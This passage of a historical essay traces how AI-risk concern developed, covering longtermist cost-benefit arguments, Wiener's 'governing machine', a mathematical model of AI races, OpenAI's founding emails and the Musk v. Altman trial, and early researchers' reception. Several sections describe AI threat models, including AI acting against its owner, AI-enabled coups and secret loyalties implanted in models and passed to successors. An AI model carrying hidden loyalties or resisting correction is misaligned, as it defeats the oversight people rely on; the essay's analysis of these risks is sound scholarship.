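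But Karnofsky had met other people who argued the way Yudkowsky rejected. When he told them that he wasn't impressed by MIRI, they would answer "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and the conversation would end there. Others told him to read "Astronomical Waste", but he complained that it never asks whether anyone is already working on the problem. Yudkowsky thought everything in the paper was correct but agreed that it needed a caveat. He said he had asked one of these people to stop making arguments from low probabilities. Muehlhauser had also found a donor who gave to MIRI because of a rough calculation presented in 2009 by Anna Salamon, one of its researchers. By 2014 she no longer thought the calculation was robust.

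Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser continued by email and released a heavily edited version of the exchange. In it, Karnofsky said he valued future people as much as present people, though he wasn't sure that creating a life was as good as saving one. He was tired of hearing that he must not care about future people. His real difficulty was that he could see how to do good in Africa but could not tell whether MIRI was right. He compared its claims to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person can turn down without finding the flaw. He said that the promised reward was incredibly exciting to an altruist, that the people promising it stood to benefit, and that the technical people he trusted thought the arguments were wrong.

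Yudkowsky answered that Karnofsky relied too much on his own sense of what was absurd. Their disagreement was about whom to trust and had little to do with moral philosophy. Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI without needing a new view of future generations.

### A case that counts only the living

If the danger is as large as Yudkowsky thought, ordinary concern for people alive today should be enough to justify taking it seriously. Shulman has argued this for years, although he also thinks the future matters a great deal. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2023) makes this argument using the methods American agencies use to evaluate road safety or pollution rules.

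They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

- Together the estimates give at least a 17 per cent risk of global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade if the risk is constant.
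- A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. Each American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
- Suppose $400 billion of spending lowers the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it comes to $646 billion.
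- About 79 per cent of the benefit, or $510 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2023.

The benefits of the spending exceed its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it's a guess, and on their most cautious assumptions the benefits no longer exceed the cost if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. The $400 billion also covers all three dangers, so the calculation doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile by itself.

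Their figures also suggest that longtermism can move AI from one serious danger among several to the top of the list. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that one would permanently destroy humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. If a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would kill similar numbers of people now alive, AI is about twice as great a threat to the living. It is a hundred times as great a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Shulman had given GiveWell a reason for this gap in 2013, saying that a nuclear winter fades and lets survivors recover, whereas a hostile AI would grow more capable.

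Caring about the far future can also justify measures that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. They argue that governments should spend only as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay, because a government that took strong longtermism literally would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minute reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

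Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on existential risk and became a fierce critic of the field, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than unpopular budgets. Torres asks readers to imagine one button that saves a billion people from electrocution and another that lowers existential risk almost undetectably. On Bostrom's numbers, the second button is the better choice. Torres fears that people who believe this could excuse atrocities, or neglect the poor, for the sake of a future that may never arrive.

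Bostrom has called the reduction of existential risk a rule of thumb and said that other moral ends exist, and most longtermists accept limits on what anyone may do for a good cause. These limits matter, but they come from outside the expected-value calculation. Karnofsky noticed this in January 2014, when he said that literal expected-value reasoning had a "much easier time justifying stealing money and giving it to charity". Torres's objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who acts on the right-hand column alone, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

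In 2022 two writers urged people in effective altruism to stop leading their pitches with the far future. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if AI might kill you and everyone you know within a few decades, there is no need to mention people in the year 30,000. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, argued in *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* that a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a lifetime, or 0.1 per cent from engineered diseases, was enough to justify most of what the movement did. One reader replied that people who already work on something important and neglected might reasonably carry on with it. That reply has some merit, since a high risk is a reason to work on a problem only if the work is likely to help. But Alexander and Nanda were right that someone who accepts their probabilities doesn't need to care about the far future to be alarmed.

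### What longtermism did for the concern

Their argument came late, so it doesn't show what moved people earlier. Earlier researchers' reasons varied. Wiener and Good gave their warnings without any calculations about future generations. The doubt that first unsettled Yudkowsky in 2000 was about a living person, Brian Atkins. By 2014 he said most of what mattered lay in the far future, but he had come to the subject through the singularity. Bostrom gave far-future reasons from the start, since his 2002 definition of existential risk is about lost potential. Beckstead's whole thesis depends on such reasons.

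For people like Bostrom and Beckstead, the moral view made extinction a subject worth studying. Most academics had no professional reason to compare asteroids, plagues and AI as possible causes of human extinction. The comparison mattered a great deal to anyone who agreed with Parfit that losing the last one per cent of humanity would be worse than losing the first 99, and it was bound to include AI.

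Longtermism also helped to justify funding the work, though less so at first. In September 2013 Shulman told GiveWell that no major philanthropist seemed to be funding work on global catastrophes mainly for the sake of future generations. Bostrom's institute had a budget of $1.1 million, and its grants often pulled its research towards the funders' interests. Large sums came later. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, for a time put its work on AI and pandemics under the heading "Longtermism", then renamed it "Global Catastrophic Risks", the term Karnofsky had preferred in 2014.

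But longtermism does not imply that AI is dangerous. That depends on what machines will be able to do and whether people can control them. Parfit cared about the far future as much as any of them, but the danger he wrote about in 1984 was nuclear war. Moral views can still affect which claims people examine and how eagerly they accept them. Shulman warned in the same conversation that published estimates of extinction risk are probably too high, because people who think the risk is large are more likely to write about it.

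## Why did they also fear that AI would give a few people too much power?

An obedient machine is enough to concentrate power if nobody can stop its owner, whereas loss of control requires a machine that acts against its owner's wishes. Wiener feared both outcomes, and the two fears are equally old.

### Wiener and the governing machine

In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. He wondered whether someone might one day build a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information on production, markets and average human psychology, and predict how people were likely to react to whatever the government did. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every political game. Dubarle wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was only a pleasant joke next to such a state.

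Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He worried that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He didn't expect the machines themselves to take over, because they were far too crude to have purposes of their own. He also thought that politicians might gain this control without the machines, if they learned to treat people as mechanically as the machines would.

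In the same book, Wiener warned that a machine that learns will not necessarily make the decisions its makers would have made. By 1950 he had published both fears, and he treated the people using the machines as the more immediate danger. The 1960 essay that Samuel attacked emphasized the danger from the machines more.

The Serbelloni group listed "aids for political megalomaniacs" among its topics in 1972, but nobody there or earlier had worked out what a superintelligence would add to the problem. A dictator needs soldiers, police and tax collectors, who can refuse to obey, but someone with a superintelligence might not need them.

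### Who chooses the goals?

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was partly an attempt to stop people like himself from ruling the world. If a handful of programmers give a superintelligence its goals, they could impose their opinions on everyone else forever. Yudkowsky wanted to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the machine's design.

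- The programmers leave their own moral views out of the machine. They write only the procedure for working out what better-informed people would want.
- The machine applies this procedure to humanity as a whole, including people whom the programmers dislike.
- It acts where the resulting wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to take less agreement than carrying it out.

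If the proposal worked, a rival group would have little to gain by seizing the machine, because the machine would already give their wishes as much weight as anyone's. But the programmers would still decide how to extrapolate a wish and how much agreement is enough, and different answers might lead to very different futures. The proposal also wouldn't stop a less scrupulous group from writing in its own goals, and if a group claimed to be following the fair procedure, it would be hard to check whether it really was.

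Bostrom's term for the world that such a machine would create was "singleton". His short 2006 paper "What is a Singleton?" defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone.

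Bostrom meant the term "singleton" to be neutral, and he saw advantages in having one. It could protect humanity's future by preventing wars and arms races and by stopping competition from slowly destroying things that people value. But a bad singleton could ruin that future, because it would have no rival to correct it.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Without a singleton, there may be a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race.

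- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
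- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Since dropping all precautions gains a team only one point, μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff because winning is worth 1. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains about 0.005 overall by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

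The teams stop cutting safety when *s* reaches 0.5. A win is then worth only 0.5, so the gain and the loss from a further cut would both be 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on complete safety if that exceeds 1.

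The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, while friendlier relations between them lower it. Surprisingly, more information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to make up the difference by taking risks. If every team knows everything, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and *s* equals the lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leading team accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

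Adding teams can occasionally lower the chance of disaster. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, the winner is likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams don't need to take risks to win. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team understands the danger perfectly and that a unit of safety always means losing a unit of speed, whereas some safety work makes a product better. Still, it shows how sensible people who all want to avoid a disaster could cause one. It also connects the two fears, because *e* measures how much each team dreads a rival's victory, and the more the teams fear one another's power, the more likely they are to lose control of the AI.

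### What DeepMind asked of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's money and computers without giving Google control.

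According to 9to5Google's summary of the magazine's reporting, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. It gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the Oxford Martin School that he had not been privy to the negotiations, but that as far as he knew Google's offer was not the highest, and DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised such a board.

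DeepMind's founders seem to have feared what a large company might do with AGI, and to have bargained over this before they were close to building it. The evidence is thin, because the account of the contract comes from an unnamed source and neither company said who sat on the board. Secrecy also weakened the safeguard, since outsiders couldn't object to a breach of a contract they had never read. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's long attempt to win more legal independence from Google had failed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups.

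Hassabis also hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, so that there would be no rivals to race against, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him. But to someone outside the team, the plan could look like a bid for world domination, and Elon Musk came to see it that way.

### OpenAI's founding emails

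On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he would rather see "someone other than Google" develop it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court papers. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

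A month later Altman sent a plan, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither of them remarked on the tension between distributing power and leaving these decisions to five rich men.

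Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The exhibits show that much of the early planning was about DeepMind. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes an email from November 2015 in which Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to convey the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The previous month, Altman had proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

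In February 2016, two years after trying to buy DeepMind himself, Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence that Hassabis had any ambition to rule.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could expect from donors, and they began negotiating the terms of a company. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who liaised with OpenAI, sent him notes on a conversation with two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. She wrote that their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, though they would accept Musk's control for the first two or three years.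 Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

In an email of 13 September that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people and wanted about a quarter of the influence for himself. Field also lists a table of shareholdings from that month, attributed to Brockman and Sutskever, which gave Musk 51.2 per cent and each of the other three founders about 11 per cent.

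On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested that he did. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they objected to any arrangement under which Musk himself "could become a dictator" if he wanted.

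Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

The email is good evidence that the fear was sincere, though it comes from a commercial negotiation in which Brockman and Sutskever stood to gain from weakening Musk's position. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and had therefore not pressed the question of control. People rarely invent such an admission in order to bargain. Zilis, who was reporting to Musk, recorded in her notes that they had raised the point three weeks earlier.

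The founders who worried about Musk also had doubts about Altman. They told him they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Altman became chief executive in 2019. As ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts, the board fired him in 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The founders' worry that the board could not restrain Musk as leader turned out to apply to Altman too.

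The testimony of 2026 deserves less weight, since everyone who gave it had a stake in the lawsuit. Altman told the court that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), which matches the notes from 2017. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he also recalled Musk saying that maybe he should pass control to his children. Only Altman's memory supports that wording. Brockman's private journal, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, is a better source. In it, he asked whether he and his colleagues wanted to be the ones who gave Musk "control of the AGI", and then listed Musk's attractions, starting with his fame and resources. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but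 its verdict didn't determine which founder had the purest motives.

### Amodei's worry and the charter

In 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (July 2017), the interviewer asked Amodei, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, how to prevent an arms race in which laboratories neglected safety. Amodei relied mainly on friendship. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, the two laboratories worked together on safety, and he thought people who knew each other could settle disagreements. He wasn't sure how this would work with many organisations, or with newcomers who joined in once they saw how powerful AI was. "My hope is that we can," he said, and added that it would not be easy.

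He also worried about who would use AGI. He suggested that its makers might begin by asking it to analyse their strategic situation, because handing it to the wrong person "could be really bad for humanity". McCarthy and Good had also hoped to ask the machine for advice. A couple of years earlier he had argued that AGI should come soon, while the world was relatively peaceful, but after a year of political instability he no longer knew whether it should.

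OpenAI tried to address both fears in its charter of April 2018. In the draft that Altman sent to Musk on 2 April, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It was also concerned that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. If a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

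Armstrong and colleagues had similarly recommended in 2013 that teams merge to reduce their number. But if OpenAI kept its promise, it would help put AGI in the hands of a single project, and the charter does not explain how that project would avoid concentrating power. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival's values were good enough, and laboratories in a race have a strong incentive to conclude that a rival's values are not.

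### Did the fear speed up the race?

Critics say that people who feared one dominant laboratory responded by founding more, and so created the race they had warned about. DeepMind came first, and Altman and Musk then founded OpenAI so that Google would not have AGI to itself. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

The emails strongly support the first step of this story. They also show that OpenAI, which wanted to prevent anyone from dominating, was racing from the start and decided that it needed to be far ahead. On the day it launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, and one item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". By December 2018 Musk was telling his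 former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse if it kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete with Google, because Google could copy any advance immediately. The same month Brockman wrote that OpenAI must not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

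The founders had three replies to the charge. Altman argued that AI was coming anyway, so the only choice was who would build it. Brockman argued in March 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". The charter added that a laboratory has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

Altman was probably right that nobody could have stopped AI in 2015. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, and computers were getting cheaper. But his argument shows only that somebody would build AGI eventually. One more well-funded competitor might still have brought the date forward. Brockman's reply depends on the competitors staying roughly equal, which is uncertain at best. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the court in 2026 that whichever company reached AGI first "would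 have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, ABC News reported.

It's hard to say how much faster the race became. Google already had a capable chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not released it widely and then hurried to do so. So OpenAI very likely caused companies to start competing publicly sooner. Whether it also brought AGI forward by months or by years depends on what Google would have done without a rival, which is impossible to establish from documents.

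The emails are also not enough to fully separate fear of a dictatorship from the wish to win, because someone who sincerely feared Hassabis would have sent much the same emails as someone who simply wanted to be first. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that what Musk really cared about was beating Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

### From a worry to a research subject

Until 2018, the people who wrote about this danger mostly treated it as a side issue in the study of superintelligence. That year Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Bostrom's institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI will be able to do, and when), the politics of AI, and the ideal system for governing it.

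Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" among the extreme risks, alongside war between great powers, misaligned machines, and competition that erodes human values. He said it could come about through means such as lie detection, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and better manipulation of opinion. None of these requires superintelligence. That made the risk easier to study, because political scientists already knew a good deal about how regimes keep power and why they lose it.

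In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They started from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs many people's cooperation, which those people can refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, that protection disappears. The paper described three ways this could become dangerous.

- Leaders could replace people who are loyal to the law with AI systems that are loyal to them. A head of state might do this openly, by automating the army.
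- Someone inside a laboratory could give AI systems a secret loyalty that survives after other organisations put them to use. An AI that helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The report explains why the usual means of correction would fail, which looser versions of the fear had not done. Its claim is also more modest than Bostrom's story about the first superintelligence, since a coup requires control of one country rather than the whole world. Its weakest point is timing, because an army would have to hand over much of its work to machines before soldiers stopped mattering. Unless AI progress was very fast, other people would have years to notice and object. Secret loyalties are harder to notice, but nobody has yet shown that one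 could survive repeated retraining and inspection by suspicious customers.

### Where the remedies conflict

Someone who worries about only one of these dangers can easily make the other one worse.

| Measure | Effect on loss of control | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| A single joint project | Ends the race and leaves time for safety | Puts one group in charge |
| Several rival laboratories | Adds pressure to cut corners | Lets each one check the others |
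| Publishing the research | Helps careless groups to catch up | Stops one company from keeping it |
| Secrecy and tight security | Keeps dangerous systems from careless groups | Hides what the insiders are doing |
| AI that always obeys its owner | Keeps the machine correctable | Gives a tyrant a perfect servant |

OpenAI's founders faced the conflict over publishing within a month of launching. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that releasing AI openly might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever conceded that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware. He thought that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk replied, "Yup". They had put safety ahead of openness, which meant the public would have to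 trust them to share the benefits.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. But a system that refuses some of its owner's orders is slightly less under control, which is what people who fear loss of control want to avoid. One possible solution is to let the system refuse to act but never resist correction or shutdown. It could then refuse to arrest the opposition, but its owner could still switch it off and retrain it to obey, so other people would have to oversee the retraining.

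A few measures help with both dangers. The race model suggests that rivals should know less about one another's capabilities, while the Forethought report recommends that more people know what a laboratory's systems can do. A laboratory can do both by informing auditors, legislators and several parts of the government, but not its competitors. A joint project is also less frightening if many countries govern it and no single official can direct its machines.

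By 2025 the argument had moved from companies to countries. Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that democracies needed to stay ahead of China, partly because he didn't trust authoritarian states with powerful AI. He said that with a two-year lead, they could perhaps spend six months making their own systems safe. This fits the race model, in which a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. He admitted that the plan might be futile. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* attacks him for the plan, arguing that an arms race between "The Good Guys" and the autocrats makes a world war more likely and is profitable for his company. The race model also supports some of this criticism, because the plan raises *e*, and a larger *e* means that the same lead allows less safety.

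## How did a small group sustain a view that most of its peers dismissed?

The early researchers could put up with ridicule because few of them depended on the people who ridiculed them. Private donors paid for their work, several had their own institutes, and they argued on blogs where an odd conclusion could raise a person's standing. These conditions explain how the view survived, but they could also have sustained a false one.

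### What it cost to say so

Scott Alexander became interested in AI risk around 2007. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* he recalls most people telling him to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it.

Some reactions at the time were milder. In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen that superhuman AI might wipe people out. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote about his talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought AI was much further off than Tallinn did, and that an intelligent species would see that life is precious. "I'm not taking this very seriously," she added, and she didn't really see why she should mind if something more intelligent took over. When a reader asked why a machine that cared only about paperclips would value diversity, she answered that it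 would find diversity useful, as ecosystems do. She was friendly, said Tallinn had raised a good point, and admitted that she knew little about the subject.

David Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's deep-learning group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, largely because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts from 2026, he recalls a labmate asking over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He found that his colleagues mostly "hadn't really thought about it", though he had expected them either to have good reasons for not worrying or to look forward to AI replacing humanity.

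Krueger says almost everyone he talked to in those years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He remembers Bengio blaming the worry on too much science fiction and arguing that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. By about 2016, researchers at conferences had become polite. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

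These memories are at least ten years old, and Krueger now thinks events have vindicated him. But he also reprints an email he sent to the laboratory's mailing list, apparently in early 2015, after Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada. He sided mostly with "the alarmists" and called for a "radical refocusing of research". He also wrote that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", which suggests that not everybody mocked him. Bengio, his supervisor, was willing to argue the question and wrote 11 of the 66 replies.

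Krueger's career survived the mockery. Pekingnology reports that he is now a professor at Montreal and that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to speak at a discussion on Capitol Hill. Students who changed research topics because of the mockery are less likely to have written about it, so published accounts may overstate how often people persisted.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal in February 2015. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively now. A year later he told Fortune (2016) that he didn't object to other people starting committees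 on the subject, but that he didn't want to be on one.

Ng's comparison, like McCarthy's in 1972, is an argument about timing, and it works only if the danger is very far away. If colonists were due on Mars in twenty years, somebody ought to be planning for them. Ng also argued in Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that software can become more intelligent without becoming sentient. That is true, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need to be sentient to resist its owner.

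The risk of losing funding probably deterred researchers more than ridicule did. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a computer science professor describes AI safety as a "fringe" topic. He says that if he were a better person he might spend more time on it, but he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students.

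### What researchers told Kruel

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing experts to ask when they expected human-level AI and how likely it was to cause human extinction. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 participants. Most of them found extinction implausible, but not because they thought AI was centuries away. Among the 20 who gave a full set of dates, the median dates were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI and 2035 for a 50 per cent chance.

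| Expert | Chance that badly designed AI causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero: "The whole idea is ludicrous" |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI |
| Michael Dyer | No figure, but people will certainly lose their dominance |

*Interview series on risks from AI* had an unusual sample. It lists the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier alongside the computer scientists, and many of the AI researchers were working specifically on AGI, so they were more likely than most to think it was coming.

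Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the most puzzling answers. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* he estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI could do about 80 per cent of human jobs by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance that such a machine would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. These figures imply a 45 per cent chance of superintelligence by about 2055. If the risk of extinction is only 0.01 per cent, the chance that a superintelligence wipes people out is at most about 1 in 4,500. He gave no reason for such confidence, and he also thought work on making AI safe should start straight away.

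Others hadn't thought about it much. The computer scientist Stan Franklin asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were "strictly half-baked" (XiXiDu, 2011, *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI*). David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina said he had long been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Peter Bentley of University College London thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. Some experts declined to answer publicly. One said he didn't know enough to state a firm opinion, though "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming", and another said his employer's policy prevented him from taking part.

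Kruel first asked about extinction from "badly done" AI, which he defined as AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Readers warned him that the question sounded loaded and might put researchers off the subject.

In 2011, Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He doubted that anybody had a good estimate of the probability. When asked whether safety should come first, he said it's hard to make something safe before anyone knows how it will work. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that when it rose, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He thought the serious study of AGI's risks would "remain fringe" until more people expected AGI within their lifetimes.

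Long before DeepMind had a product to advertise, Legg said that he feared AI more than anything else, so hindsight can't explain his concern. His example also shows that a person could hold this fear and still try to build AI.

### Donors, institutes and blogs

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 about twenty people near San Francisco were worried about AI, though many more commented on the blogs. A few rich donors could support a group that small. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to the Singularity Institute in 2006. Tallinn, who told Edge that he had sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005, also became a donor. In 2012 he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, who had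 once placed believers in the singularity on the fringe.

Donors' money mattered because it wasn't controlled by a committee of AI professors, who would very likely have spent it on something else. The Singularity Institute could employ people without degrees. Bostrom's institute belonged to a university, but its researchers didn't have to persuade a computer science department that their subject was a real field of study. The drawback was that funding depended on a donor's enthusiasm instead of expert review.

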